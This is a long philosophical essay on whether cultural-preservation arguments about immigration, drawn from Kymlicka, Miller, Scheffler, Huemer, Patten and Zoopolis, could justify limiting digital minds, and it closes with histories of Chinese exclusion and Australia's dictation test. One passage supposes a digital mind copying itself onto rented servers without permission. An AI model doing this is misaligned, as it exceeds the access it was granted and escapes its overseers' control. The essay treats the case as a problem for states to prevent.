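Kymlicka makes his defence of borders conditional on how wealth is shared. According to an AI-generated abstract of his *Liberal nationalism and cosmopolitan justice* (2006), a nation may claim self-determination only if it uses no more than a fair share of the world's resources, and its right to restrict immigration depends on its commitment to redistributing wealth abroad. Because the abstract isn't in Kymlicka's own words, it is poor evidence of how strict he meant the condition to be, but the reasoning behind the condition is clear enough. People may favour their compatriots only within a global scheme that is fundamentally impartial, and an outsider can accept a closed border if she has a fair chance of a good life on her own side of it.

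The political theorist Arash Abizadeh reaches a similar conclusion, although he wants borders to be much more open. In *Liberal Egalitarian Arguments for Closed Borders* (2006), he considers the claim that unlimited immigration would make welfare states collapse. He says that even if this were true, it would justify closing borders only temporarily, and only if rich countries meanwhile helped to extend welfare to the people they kept out.

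The condition would first give humans who limit digital minds duties to other humans. Suppose a few rich countries own most of the world's computing capacity and restrict digital minds at home to protect their cultures. A poorer country that wanted a million digital teachers could complain that the rich countries were leaving the capacity idle. The rich countries would have to share the capacity or what they earn from it.

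If digital minds with interests already exist somewhere, they have claims to resources, mainly electricity, hardware and maintenance. An equal share for each mind would not work, because a group could increase its claim by copying its members. A fixed share for the whole group avoids this. If ten thousand minds shared the output of one small power station and then doubled their number, each would have half as much electricity, so they would have a reason to limit their copying. But the new copies would be poor because of a decision they had no part in, like children who grow up in a country that earlier governments ruined. A fixed share also leaves the number of digital minds largely up to the minds themselves, which advocates of a cap want to prevent. If humans handed over the resources and also capped the population, they would be deciding how many descendants another people may have.

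Money cannot replace admission in every case. A refused migrant who receives help can use it in her own country. But if human states own all the data centres and all of them refuse to admit a digital mind, that mind has nowhere to spend its fair share, so at least one state would have to host it.

The condition is easiest to satisfy if nobody ever makes a digital mind, because there would be no digital minds to claim a share. Humanity could use all the energy it produces and still comply. Kymlicka designed the condition to justify borders to people who exist and want to cross them, so it does not settle whether preventing a population from existing would itself be a loss.

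### Abizadeh's replies and the Canadian evidence

Abizadeh makes two replies to *Territorial Boundaries*. First, he denies that liberal democracy needs a single national culture in any thick sense. Second, he argues that even if it needs some cultural common ground that the state must promote, this does not require closed borders. People move freely between the culturally varied provinces of federal states, and between the countries of a union of states. Abizadeh adds that if heavy immigration threatened integration, Canada should have had trouble with it, because it had the highest immigration rate per head of any industrialised liberal democracy. Kymlicka himself, surveying the evidence in a 1998 book, found that Canada did better than comparable countries on every relevant measure.

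This fact is awkward for Kymlicka, but it shows only that a society can integrate a large number of newcomers it has selected. Canada takes in many immigrants and chooses them carefully, and Kymlicka has since written that it arguably has the most self-interested immigration policy in the world. The evidence does support Abizadeh's thesis, which is only that borders should be considerably more open than they are.

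Canada's methods of integrating immigrants might not work for digital minds. According to Laws, Kymlicka thinks citizenship helps immigrants integrate because people who feel secure put down roots, join local projects, worry about how their children are doing and make the effort to learn the language. A digital mind may have no children and may already know the language. It would need other reasons to care about the place, which no one has yet had to identify.

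Abizadeh's first reply is more useful to people who oppose a cap. If democracy can do without a thick common culture, digital minds that obey the law and accept election results would not harm it by having odd tastes. Abizadeh accepts restrictions on people who intend to destroy liberal institutions, but only if the state reasonably suspects them and they could do the damage. A state that followed this rule would examine particular systems, and could not exclude one system because another was subversive.

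### Membership penalties and multicultural nationalism

Kymlicka has become more worried about what national identity does to minorities. In *The Ethics of Membership in Multicultural Societies*, a paper he gave in Paris in 2021, he imagines passengers getting off a plane. Nobody may torture or enslave any of them, because they are all human beings, but only some have the membership rights to settle in the country, work there and vote. Like Miller, he thinks that a generous welfare state depends on people's sense of belonging together, although common humanity is enough to make them help a tourist who falls ill. National stories about who "we" are have created most of this sense of belonging, and Kymlicka doubts that anything else is ready to replace them.

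The same stories also lead people to doubt some members' commitment. Kymlicka and his colleagues asked Canadians about immigrants, Indigenous peoples and French-speaking Quebeckers. Respondents generally accepted that these minorities were in real need and were not to blame for it. But they rated all three as less committed to the country on all eight questions about commitment, such as whether members would make sacrifices for other Canadians, contributed their fair share, or would volunteer to fight in a war. Kymlicka calls this a membership penalty. It reduced support for giving minorities ordinary welfare benefits and for spending on their particular needs, and it had a greater effect than beliefs about laziness or need.

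None of the usual explanations accounts for the penalty on all three groups. Racism cannot explain a penalty on the mostly white Québécois, and alarm at rapid change cannot explain one on peoples who lived in Canada before the English did. Kymlicka suspects that the majority sees its own political demands as proof that it cares about the country but sees a minority's demands as selfish, though he calls this speculative. The survey covered one country at one time, so it could not show whether multicultural policies had made the penalty larger or smaller.

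Kymlicka calls his remedy multicultural nationalism. A country would keep a national story but tell it so that minorities who ask for recognition appear as contributors to a common project. He rejects the more radical course of abolishing membership and relying on human rights alone. He points out that members of the great civil rights movements wanted to be recognised as fully American or fully French, and that it would have been a hollow victory to learn that nobody was American or French any longer.

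Digital minds would probably face a heavy membership penalty, and it would be hard to tell how much of it was unjust. Kymlicka grants that majorities are sometimes right to doubt a minority's commitment, as the Czechs were about the Sudeten Germans who helped the Nazis dismember Czechoslovakia. He thinks such doubts are plainly unfair in Canada, where all three minorities fought beside the majority in two world wars. Digital minds would find it harder to prove their commitment. A company could train one to profess devotion to Canada, and one that volunteered for a war might risk little because it had a backup copy. Kymlicka's remedy helps a majority notice commitment that already exists, so someone would first need a way to check whether digital minds have it. Admitting them slowly would not be enough either, since the Québécois have been in Canada for centuries and still face the penalty.

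Esma Baycan-Herzog (2026), in *A Moderate Methodological Nationalist Critique of Multicultural Nationalism*, doubts that Kymlicka's remedy would include immigrants as fully as he hopes. She uses "methodological nationalism" to mean the habit of picturing the world as a set of separate nation-states, each with a settled territory and people. She finds this habit in Kymlicka's claim that democracy needs a stable unit. His example is Northern Ireland, where republicans and unionists both accepted democracy but disagreed about which country the territory belonged to, and politics broke down. Baycan-Herzog replies that such units look stable mainly to people whose own membership nobody questions. Successive changes to British nationality law turned Commonwealth citizens into immigrants, and Brexit did the same to citizens of other EU countries. She asks whether keeping the unit stable means admitting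 no more immigrants or fixing one migration policy for good, and finds no answer in Kymlicka's work.

Baycan-Herzog also criticises Kymlicka's suggestion that nationhood should stay in the background, as it does on a television weather map that shows only one country. He favours this because minorities do worse when people are reminded of nationhood. She thinks such unexamined habits help to exclude immigrants. She would also like the research to consider other causes of hostility, such as the success of right-wing populist parties, and to ask immigrants what they think of the majority's relationship to the nation.

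Kymlicka could fairly answer that people may agree on a country's borders while disagreeing about whom it should admit. But the British examples show that a state can redefine its people without moving its borders. The difficulty would be worse with digital minds. One might run on a server in Ireland, store its memories in Finland and work with clients in Brazil, and its operator could move all of it overnight. If membership depends on living in a territory, somebody has to decide where such a mind lives, and that decision would also determine which country's limit applied to it.

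### Animals as citizens, sovereigns and denizens

In the Paris paper, Kymlicka remarks that young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and animals can never force their way into politics and have to wait until those in power invite them. In *Zoopolis* (2011), he and Sue Donaldson had already worked out what inviting animals might involve. Christiane Bailey (2013), in a review also titled *Zoopolis*, explains that the book gives animals rights on the same two levels as the passengers on the plane. Every sentient animal has a right not to be killed, enslaved or harmed by humans, because what happens to it matters to it. What else humans owe it depends on its relationship to their society, and the book describes three such relationships.

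Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens. Humans brought these animals into society and bred them over generations to be useful there, so they belong to it, though at present as a lower caste. Citizenship would give a cow or a dog the right to live in the country and to have its interests count when people decide what is in the public interest. Donaldson and Kymlicka think such animals can even take part in politics, as some people with severe cognitive disabilities do, by showing what they want to others who know them well enough to interpret it.

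Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals should have sovereignty over the places where they live. These animals feed themselves and raise their young without people, so humans should stop expanding into their territory and help them only in ways that leave them independent. Animals such as squirrels, pigeons and rats are neither wild in this sense nor domesticated. They live in towns, often because towns suit them, but do not share people's lives as dogs do. Donaldson and Kymlicka would make them denizens, with a secure right to stay but not the full rights and duties of citizens. They acknowledge that this status has often been used to disguise the exploitation of people, but believe it need not be.

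Under the book's rules, people may limit animal numbers. A town need not welcome more pigeons or rats, and it may put up barriers, lock away its rubbish and stop people from feeding birds so that fewer animals come and fewer breed. But once animals have settled and have nowhere else to go, the town may not poison them or drive them out, and must find a way to live with them. A society may use contraception on domesticated animals or keep the sexes apart if the animals do not control their own numbers, since it will have to care for the offspring.

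In Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, a society may not go so far as to let domesticated animals die out. Some earlier defenders of animal rights wanted to do that by caring for the living animals but breeding no more. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare domesticated animals to the freed slaves of the United States. Slavery was a terrible way to bring people into a society, but justice then required the country to accept them as equal citizens, and sending them to Africa would not have undone the wrong.

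These limits depend on how many animals a society can care for and on what people and animals need to live side by side, not on protecting human culture. A village could refuse more dogs because it could not look after them, but it would need a different theory to justify refusing them because they were changing village customs.

### Which status would suit a digital mind

Most digital minds would resemble domesticated animals more than immigrants. Humans would have designed them to serve human purposes and brought them into homes and offices, which makes them members on Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory. Under Kymlicka's argument about borders, a state that met the fair-share condition might refuse a foreign system to protect its societal culture. But, as on Miller's view, it could not treat systems made by its own firms as outsiders.

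Donaldson and Kymlicka do not claim that anyone had to domesticate animals in the first place, so their book gives no reason to create the first digital mind. Once some exist, completely halting the creation of more would be less drastic than halting animal breeding. Cattle would disappear within a few decades if none were born, but a digital mind might run for as long as somebody maintained it, so a state could stop adding to the population without ending it. Donaldson and Kymlicka could thus accept a tighter limit on new digital minds than on calves, as long as the existing ones kept running and had no strong interest in copying themselves. Bailey notes that whether animals have an interest in reproducing is a hard question. Digital minds could at least answer it for themselves, though a firm might have trained them to give the answer it preferred.

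That worry about training also arises for animals. Bailey describes a distinction that Donaldson and Kymlicka draw in a later paper between micro agency and macro agency. A horse that chooses which path to take on a ride has micro agency, but somebody else has decided that it will carry a rider. An animal with macro agency could choose how to live and whether to have anything to do with humans. Many digital assistants would have only micro agency. An assistant might decide which letter to answer first but never be able to stop being an assistant. A state that made such systems citizens would have to offer them real alternatives before it could trust that they were as content as they seemed.

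Some digital minds would fit the other statuses. A system that copied itself onto rented servers without permission would be rather like the pigeons. A state could make such copying harder, for example by requiring server companies to check who their customers are. But if the copies turned out to have morally weighty interests and nowhere else to run, the rule for denizens would forbid deleting them merely because they were uninvited. This rule is generous to something that can multiply in minutes, so a state would have strong reason to focus on prevention. The rule would not require a state to tolerate dangerous systems, just as it does not require people to share a town with an animal that attacks them.

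Sovereignty would suit digital minds that ran their own affairs on their own hardware. It would appeal to people who want to preserve a human culture, because the two populations could live apart and humans would not need to limit the number of digital minds. But the separate community would need land and power, and humans would have to stop expanding into whatever it received. Unlike wild animals, digital minds trained on human books might also want human company, and separation would then deprive them of it.

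### Two objections to *Zoopolis*

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane objects to sorting animals by membership. In *Cosmozoopolis* (2013) he argues that an animal's entitlements should depend on its interests, and that Donaldson and Kymlicka's scheme unfairly favours domesticated animals over the rest. A rat can suffer from cold and hunger just as a dog can. Digital minds illustrate the problem even more clearly. Suppose a family's digital companion has an exact copy, with the same memories and wishes, abandoned on a distant server. Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's scheme, the family's companion would be a citizen and its copy at best a denizen.

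Donaldson and Kymlicka answered in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013) that a theory of animal rights has to take membership in bounded communities seriously. Kymlicka's later argument about the civil rights movements supports this view, because it holds that being at home in a particular society is a good that universal rights do not provide. This explains why the companion has a claim on the family, and on the country where it has spent its life, that its copy lacks, but not why the copy should get less of what both of them need, such as electricity and protection from deletion. Donaldson and Kymlicka already give every sentient animal a right to life, and for digital minds they could extend the universal rights to include the means of staying in existence. Cochrane would then have less to object to, but human governments would have to spend much more.

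Andrée-Anne Cormier and Mauro Rossi argue in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis* (2018) that if a deer has a right to life, it is odd for humans to respect the sovereignty of a community in which wolves kill deer every day. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that wild communities can look after themselves and that humans could not police predation without permanently taking over their lives. Cormier and Rossi do not think this removes the duty to intervene.

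The defence of sovereignty would be weaker still for a community of digital minds in which the strong deleted the weak to free up memory. Unlike wolves, digital minds might be able to live without killing and to consider whether they should kill. Human states do not normally accept that sovereignty entitles a government to massacre its own population. A state that sent digital minds off to govern themselves, to keep its own culture unchanged, would therefore still have to monitor what happened to them and might have to take some of them back.

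## The case against a right to keep a culture from changing

Miller and Kymlicka both accept that a culture may change a great deal without anyone wronging its members. Their opponents think this leaves a right to culture with very little to protect. If change is normal and often welcome, defenders of limits have to explain which changes people may prevent, and why they may do so by keeping others out.

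### Scheffler on hosts and immigrants

Immigration changes both the people who move and the people they join. A family that leaves Lahore for Leeds cannot live quite as it did, because the climate, the school day and the neighbours are different. A street in Leeds where several such families settle will change too. In *Immigration and the significance of culture*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2009) thinks that attempts to stop these changes rest on a mistake about how cultures survive. People keep a tradition alive by extending it creatively to circumstances their ancestors never met. For example, a wedding custom lasts in a new city because couples work out how to observe it in a rented hall.

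Scheffler argues that immigrants have no general right to resist the changes a new society demands of them, and that the society has no general right to restrict immigrants to preserve its national culture. In his view, justice requires that immigrants have the same basic rights, liberties, opportunities and economic resources as everyone else. They can then use these to live by whatever mix of old and new values they find worthwhile, without needing special cultural rights.

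Scheffler makes an exception for a nation's public political culture. A state has to pass laws in some language and run its institutions in some way, so it cannot treat its own political culture as just one of the many cultures within its borders. This puts pressure on newcomers, but Scheffler does not think the pressure is unjust in itself, and he expects a decent society to soften it through much informal accommodation. On this view, a Danish government could require digital minds to obey Danish law and address courts in Danish, but it could not turn them away for influencing Danish humor.

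Scheffler's argument is very effective against strong preservationism but less effective against Miller, who rejects cultural rigidity and asks only that citizens have some control over the direction of change. People can campaign for Welsh-speaking schools while understanding that Welsh will keep changing. Miller has more difficulty answering Scheffler's point that immigrants and natives have the same interest in continuity. Nobody thinks this interest entitles immigrants to stop the host society from changing, and if both groups had a general right to control cultural change, each could use it against the other. Miller can reply that outsiders have no right to enter, but then his position depends more on that claim than on anything special about culture.

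Half of Scheffler's argument is about the liberties and resources a state owes immigrants, so it doesn't apply to digital minds that nobody has made yet. His claim that a society has no general right to preserve its culture still applies. If it is correct, a society needs some other reason to stop its own members from making digital minds or working with them.

### Waldron on cultural materials

Kymlicka's defence of borders depends on the idea that people need a culture to give them meaningful choices. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in 1992 that people need cultural materials, such as stories, roles and examples of how to live, but that these need not come from one intact culture. A girl in Lisbon might learn about courage from a Greek myth, about loyalty from a Japanese film and about ambition from an American biography. These examples give her plenty to choose from, even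 though they come from different cultures.

In *Rethinking Culture*, Patten (2011) recounts Kymlicka's answer that such materials mean something to people only once they have entered a shared vocabulary, based on a common language and practices. The girl in Lisbon, for example, read the Greek myth in Portuguese and talked about it with Portuguese friends. Patten finds this unconvincing, though he defends multicultural policies. He argues that people from quite different cultures need very little common ground to understand each other, because they can improvise a conversation as long as the situation offers enough clues to what each of them means.

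Waldron's point seems right about most people in large, well-connected societies. It is less comforting for someone whose language is disappearing, because she may lose the people she could tell her stories to, even if she keeps every story in translation. Jeffers (2015) defends deliberate preservation against both Waldron and Scheffler in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*.

Digital minds could greatly increase the supply of cultural materials. A system trained on the folk tales of every country could tell a child in Lisbon a Samoan story that no Portuguese publisher had ever printed. But Waldron's argument requires the materials to be varied, and if most systems descended from two or three models that favored similar stories, children everywhere might hear the same few. Waldron's reasoning would then support measures to keep the systems different from each other, but not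 a cap on their number, because having fewer systems would not make them more varied.

### Caplan on other people's choices

The economist Bryan Caplan rejects a right to culture altogether. In an April 2019 post on Econlib, he argued that culture is simply "other people": whom they marry, how they raise their children, what they cook, which films they watch and what religion they practise. He called a right to one's culture "literally totalitarian" because it would be a right to govern all these choices.

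Caplan's example is his parents, who were born in the 1930s and have seen most of the America they grew up in disappear. He thinks they are entitled to keep living the old way, complain about the new one and try to persuade younger people to go back, but not to ask the government to force anyone to. Caplan expects the objection that immigration is different from gradual change at home, and he answers by asking whether you have more in common culturally with your grandparents or with foreigners your own age. He says anyone who has to think about it has already admitted that the two kinds of change are similar in size.

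That may be true, but they could differ in more than size. Miller would say that grandchildren changed the culture as members of it. Caplan's charge of totalitarianism also applies only to a right to guarantee that a culture survives. A government can influence a culture a little without controlling every marriage and meal, as democracies already do when they pay for orchestras or set a school syllabus.

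The fact that a good depends on other people's choices also doesn't mean that the public may never protect it. *Immigration, justice, and culture* (Perry 1995) classes cultural community as a public good, meaning roughly that one person's enjoyment of it leaves as much for others and that nobody can easily control who benefits. Such a community can exist without the state, but the state can nurture it. Clean air also depends on what other people do, and a city may limit traffic to protect it. The comparison is imperfect, because exhaust fumes make people ill whether or not they mind them, whereas a neighbour's new religion doesn't make anyone ill. Still, Caplan would need to show that every measure to protect a cultural good violates somebody's rights, and a subsidy for poetry does not obviously do so.

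Caplan's argument is strongest against a cap on machines that have no interests, though this might seem the easiest kind of cap to defend. Such a cap would restrict human beings in the matters he lists, such as whose films they watch, whom they fall in love with and who helps them bring up their children. A man who wants to spend his evenings with a digital companion is making a choice about his own life, even if several million similar choices would empty the pubs. Defenders of limits can reply that people in Caplan's cultural marketplace are supposed to make their own choices, and that a firm that designs the companion to change what the man wants has made some of his choices for him. This reply justifies rules against manipulation, and it would justify a cap only if such rules did not work.

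### Huemer on coercion, and a reply

In *Is There a Right to Immigrate?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict immigration. He imagines Marvin, who is starving and sets off to buy bread at a market where people are willing to trade with him. Sam stops him by force, and Marvin goes home and dies. Sam would only have failed to help Marvin if he had refused to sell him bread, but he harms Marvin by preventing other people from selling it, even though he did not cause Marvin's hunger.

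Huemer concludes that people have a right not to suffer seriously harmful coercion, unless special circumstances cancel or outweigh that right. He thinks the United States government treats many would-be immigrants as Sam treats Marvin in his story, because it uses armed guards to keep them away from Americans who would gladly employ them. The government therefore needs a clear and powerful justification, and economic competition does not provide one. You may not lock Bob up on the day of his job interview just because he would do the job for less money than you would. Huemer finds the other popular reasons for restriction inadequate too, including the wish to protect a national culture. The equivalent in his story is Sam's desire to live among people who think and behave as he does, which plainly does not excuse letting Marvin starve.

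The reply to Huemer is that this description makes the cultural interest look trivial. People whose whole way of life disappears lose more than the similar neighbours they prefer. They may no longer feel at home anywhere, which is a serious loss by most standards. Many people who dislike border controls still accept that outsiders may not settle on land reserved for Indigenous peoples. *Culture, Free Movement, and Open Borders* (2010) notes that the philosopher Michael Dummett favoured relatively open borders but agreed that protecting a vulnerable culture might sometimes justify closing them. Many migrants are also not in Marvin's position. Some want a somewhat better job or prefer another country, so excluding them does less harm and needs a weaker justification.

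This reply shows only that Huemer has not ruled out that cultural loss could outweigh a claim to enter, because he compares a grave harm to the migrant with a minor annoyance to the host. A fair comparison has to consider how much of a culture is at risk and how badly off the excluded people would be. In a large country with a widely spoken language, the migrant would usually have the better case.

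A digital mind could be in almost exactly Marvin's position. Suppose one pays for its own servers by translating contracts for customers in Portugal, and Portugal then forbids its citizens to hire digital minds, to protect Portuguese culture. The mind can no longer pay its bills and shuts down. Portugal did not delete it, but it blocked the trade the mind needed to survive, as Sam did to Marvin. If such a mind had interests, Portugal would need a far better reason for the ban than a general dislike of change.

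If a digital mind does not exist yet, only the people who want to make or use it could complain of coercion, and many of them would suffer no serious harm. A customer who goes without a digital tennis partner is not seriously harmed, so Huemer's principle hardly protects her. A patient whose only effective therapist would have been a digital mind has a much stronger complaint.

### Cultural reasons for letting people in

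*Culture, Free Movement, and Open Borders* argues that would-be migrants, like their hosts, have cultural interests, and that these often count in favour of movement. It criticises the common framing of border debates as a conflict between the culture of rich hosts and the poverty of people who want to enter. The paper discusses Gypsies and Travellers in England, for whom moving about is part of a way of life, and the Kurds, who live across several borders drawn by other people. It also discusses laws under which Israel, Germany and Japan have admitted people because of ethnic or cultural kinship, though it does not defend Israel's.

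The paper distinguishes several kinds of cultural claim. One person may want access to her own culture, a group may want to practise and preserve a culture together, or a people may want a political unit in which its culture predominates. Of these, access is the interest a digital mind could most plausibly have. A digital mind might, for example, have spent six years in an online circle of poets who write in Occitan, a minority language of southern France. If France blocked the mind, it would lose its friends and audience, and it could hardly find replacements in Norway.

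Miller would presumably tell this mind what he tells the aspiring opera singer, that an adequate range of options is enough. The paper points out that writers who deny that migrants may demand entry for cultural reasons often allow states to choose among migrants for cultural reasons. If an attachment to Occitan poetry matters enough for France to consider it when selecting migrants, it is strange that it should count for nothing when a migrant cites it as a reason to be let in.

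According to the paper, freedom of movement includes the freedom to stay, much as freedom of religion includes the freedom to have none. Digital minds might need this protection more than people do. An operator could instantly move an assistant from a hospital in Porto to a bank in São Paulo, and it would lose its colleagues and the local jokes it had learned. Anyone who thinks that belonging to a culture justifies keeping digital minds out should hesitate to let their owners uproot them once they are in.

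This argument assumes that taking part in a culture can matter to a digital mind. A system could write Occitan verse all day without caring whether it ever wrote another line. If it kept returning to a poetry circle unasked when it could do other things, that would be some evidence that it cared, although its training might have produced the habit even if it didn't. If digital minds do care about taking part, a cultural limit would be unusually hard on them. An ordinary immigrant wants many things from a country, such as a job or clean water, and might get some of them elsewhere. A digital mind with electricity and a secure server may want little from France except conversation with the French. But it would change French culture through those conversations, so a limit could protect the culture only by taking away what the mind most wanted.

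### Outsiders to human culture or its heirs

The argument so far has assumed that digital minds come from outside a culture, but whether they do depends on what a culture is. Shared beliefs and values don't define a culture well. Danes disagree with each other about many things and share many of their views with Swedes. If a culture consisted of beliefs, it would also end whenever its members changed their minds.

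Patten defines a culture by its history. People share a culture to the extent that they were formed by a common set of influences that differs from those that formed other people. These influences include families, schools, workplaces, government, the media and language. He compares this to how many biologists define a species, by its line of descent rather than by a list of traits. Members of a culture may react to the same upbringing in opposite ways, as siblings do, and still share the culture.

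Patten distinguishes a culture that has changed from one that has been lost. In his view, a culture continues for as long as its existing members control how newcomers, including children, are brought up in it. He borrows the case of Misael, a skilled archer from the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon, who moved his family to a river town so that his children could attend a better school. They would learn in Spanish, with mostly non-Machiguenga pupils and teachers, and later work for non-Machiguenga bosses. If enough families did the same, the culture would disappear within a generation or two, even though everyone had chosen to move. Patten agrees with Kymlicka that Quebec's culture survived the 1960s. His reason is that French-speaking Quebeckers had raised the generation that transformed it, and that generation went on to raise the next.

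Patten's account supports Scheffler's claim that a living culture needs no fixed content. It also lets defenders of limits count losing control over how a culture passes to the next generation as a loss, without requiring the culture to stay the same. A flood of songs by digital minds would not cause that loss, but letting digital minds run the nurseries might.

Danes might not lose control of a nursery even if its teachers were digital. Patten says that a group controls a school if its members hold most of the important positions, if enough pupils come from the group's families, or both. A nursery with digital teachers and Danish children could therefore still count as Danish. This test seems too generous if a foreign company wrote the teachers' characters and the children spend ten hours a day with them. But if the digital teachers were themselves members of Danish culture, there would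 be no loss of control, because Danes would still be bringing up Danish children.

A mind trained on human writing can reasonably be said to belong to the culture that produced the writing. Patten insists that cultural descent does not depend on blood, because people of any ancestry can enter institutions that other people's ancestors founded and be shaped by them within a generation or two. If ancestry does not matter, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should. Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar write in *Artificial Persons* that a system trained on vast amounts of human writing would absorb people's literature and philosophy along with their "stupid squabbles, petty resentments, and bizarre fixations". They think it would probably understand the human point of view better than humans could understand the system's.

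The Philosophical Salon's *How Not to Be Replaced* describes another of Scheffler's ideas, that much of what people care about depends on the expectation that later generations will carry it on. Without that expectation, they might lose interest in cancer research, in training rabbinical scholars or in making art for a future audience. A cancer researcher could be happy for a digital mind to finish her work. A rabbi with no human pupils might be glad to have a digital one, or he might feel that a pupil who cannot keep the Sabbath has learned about the tradition without joining it.

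The main objection, which the rabbi's doubt suggests, is that learning from a culture's records is different from growing up in it. A historian may know more about medieval Florence than any Florentine of the time did, but nobody would call him a Florentine. A child learns table manners from her grandmother's frowns, and she learns what a promise is by breaking one and seeing her friend's face. Most of this is never written down, and the child also has to live with the people who taught her.

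The objection is strong, but records can sometimes do more than it suggests. Patten notes that when a culture has no living members, people who want to revive it expose themselves to its language, texts and practices. He regards the revived culture as a real one with an interrupted history. Such revivals usually begin with people who already value the culture and make an effort to learn it, whereas a digital mind would not have chosen its training. But children do not choose their upbringing either. A digital mind might also go on learning after its training, from people who showed their disapproval when it behaved badly. A system that had worked in a Danish village for ten years, with neighbours correcting its manners throughout, would have learned from much more than records.

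The word "distinct" in Patten's definition raises a further difficulty. A system that had read everything, from Danish cookery books to Brazilian court judgments, would have a formative context that no human has ever had. It would share some of that context with Danes but all of it with other systems trained the same way, so by Patten's definition the systems might well have a culture of their own.

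Both answers can be partly right. Patten observes that in 1800 the cultures of France and French Canada each continued the French culture of 1600, although by then they were clearly different. Digital minds could be a similar branch. They would be heirs of human culture as it stood when they were trained, but newcomers to Denmark as it is today. That inheritance need not give them a right to enter, just as a shared French heritage doesn't give a Québécois the right to settle in Lyon. But it would be wrong to exclude them on the ground that they had nothing to do with the culture, and a state that wanted them to belong more fully could arrange for Danes to take a greater part in training them.

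### Artificial persons and the duty to change

*Artificial Persons* goes beyond the claim that cultures may change and holds that a liberal society would sometimes have to change. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on the philosopher John Rawls, who said that a being needs two capacities to count as a full member of society in matters of political justice. It must be capable of a sense of justice, which roughly means understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting on them, and it must be able to form, revise and pursue its own idea of a good life. They argue that a system could have both capacities without feeling anything. It would then be a person whose claims others had to take seriously, and the state could not first demand proof that it had experiences.

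The arrival of such persons would be unsettling. Besides copying themselves, they might merge with their copies or restore earlier versions of themselves, so nobody could say for certain how many there were. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that a liberal society should be able to make constitutional room for them without collapsing, but that it "must change deeply and permanently". The two authors accept that the instability is serious, but deny that it could justify making sentience a condition of moral and political standing, because a new kind of person could never pass that test.

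Their argument addresses that condition, not limits on numbers, but it creates a problem for anyone who would refuse membership to artificial persons for cultural reasons. If the upheaval of an entire political order does not justify denying a person standing, a cultural change such as a shift in the nation's taste in music can hardly justify it. Miller would agree about persons who already live in the country, since he requires equal citizenship for them.

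Defenders of limits can still accept much of the paper. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current system has the two capacities, and they think future systems would have them only if someone designed them to. They treat whether anyone should do so as an open question that societies may soon face, and they consider it a serious mistake to create artificial persons without thinking through the consequences. A limit on creating artificial persons is therefore compatible with everything they say about how to treat them afterwards. They also reject simply giving artificial persons the same package of rights that humans have. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons would live under one constitution or as separate peoples with an agreement between them, and either arrangement could include rules about copying.

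A wide range of political and civil groups already want a limit of this kind. By endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a 2026 statement that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, they have demanded that nobody design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". That would spare a society the duty to make constitutional room for artificial persons, but it would do very little to preserve a culture. A company could comply by building systems that fell just short of personhood, and then sell ten million of them to write songs, teach children and keep people company.

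## How fears of demographic replacement have been used against people

David Miller, Scheffler and others debate what a decent government may do to protect a culture. Many people distrust the idea of such protection because of what actual governments have done. Replacement rhetoric presents a group's growth in numbers as the displacement of the rightful population, often through a deliberate plot. For about 150 years, politicians and writers have used it to justify bans, quotas and expulsions, and several murderers have acted on it.

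### Chinese exclusion in the United States

The United States at first encouraged Chinese workers to come. An 1868 treaty welcomed them but withheld naturalisation, according to *Chae Chan Ping v. United States*, the human rights organisation ICAAD's summary of a later court case. Within ten years, politicians on the west coast wanted to keep them out. According to the encyclopedia article *Chinese Exclusion Act 1882*, a congressional committee in 1877 documented beliefs that Chinese workers took American jobs, could not function in a democracy and refused to learn English. The last two complaints closely resemble modern worries about a nation's public culture.

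The *Chinese Exclusion Act, Chapter 126, 1882* stopped Chinese labourers from entering the United States for ten years. The transcript published by the US National Archives opens with the government's opinion that their coming "endangers the good order of certain localities". Americans complained that the Chinese would not join the nation, but section 14 of the Act forbade every court to admit them to citizenship. An immigrant who had kept a shop in Sacramento for twenty years could not become a citizen, however good his English was.

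The 1880 census counted about 105,000 Chinese people in a US population of 50 million, or roughly one in 475. They made up nearly 9% of California's population, but even there they were far from displacing anyone.

Chae Chan Ping, a labourer who had lived in San Francisco since 1875, left to visit China in June 1887 with a certificate entitling him to return. While he was sailing back, Congress cancelled all such certificates, which ICAAD says stranded about 20,000 labourers abroad. Officials would not let him off the ship. In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Stephen Field, writing for the court, described the Chinese as strangers who lived apart and kept their own customs, and he repeated the warning that they might soon overrun the west coast. He wrote that a nation's highest duty was to resist foreign encroachment, whether it came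 from a government or from "vast hordes of its people".

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Fong Yue Ting v. United States*, quoted Field's passage and applied it to people already living in the country. A new law required Chinese labourers to hold certificates of residence or face deportation. Justice Horace Gray held for the majority that a nation's right to expel foreigners is as absolute as its right to keep them out. Field himself dissented, along with two other justices. He still thought Congress could exclude immigrants, but he considered banishing lawful residents a very different matter and warned that the majority's theory would permit "the most shocking brutality conceivable".

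In September 1885, white miners at Rock Springs, Wyoming, killed at least 28 Chinese miners and burned down their homes. Congress made Chinese exclusion permanent in 1902 and repealed it only in 1943, when China was an American ally in the Second World War. The Senate condemned the Chinese Exclusion Act in a 2011 resolution, and the House did the same in 2012.

### Australia's dictation test

The new Commonwealth of Australia passed the Immigration Restriction Act in 1901. The law aimed to limit non-white immigration, particularly from Asia, and keep the country "British", as the National Archives of Australia's *The Immigration Restriction Act 1901* explains. At the time, about 30,000 of Australia's 3.8 million people had been born in China.

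Australia's Immigration Restriction Act of 1901 did not mention race. The British government feared that an explicit colour bar would offend Japan and Britain's own subjects in India, so the Australian Parliament used a language test instead. An immigration officer could dictate 50 words to any arriving migrant in a European language of the officer's choice, and could make sure the migrant failed to write them down by choosing a language the migrant didn't know. Someone who spoke perfect English might be tested in Swedish. In 1934 the government had an officer test Egon Kisch, a Czech journalist and communist who knew several languages, in Scottish Gaelic. The High Court ruled that Scottish Gaelic was not a European language under the Act.

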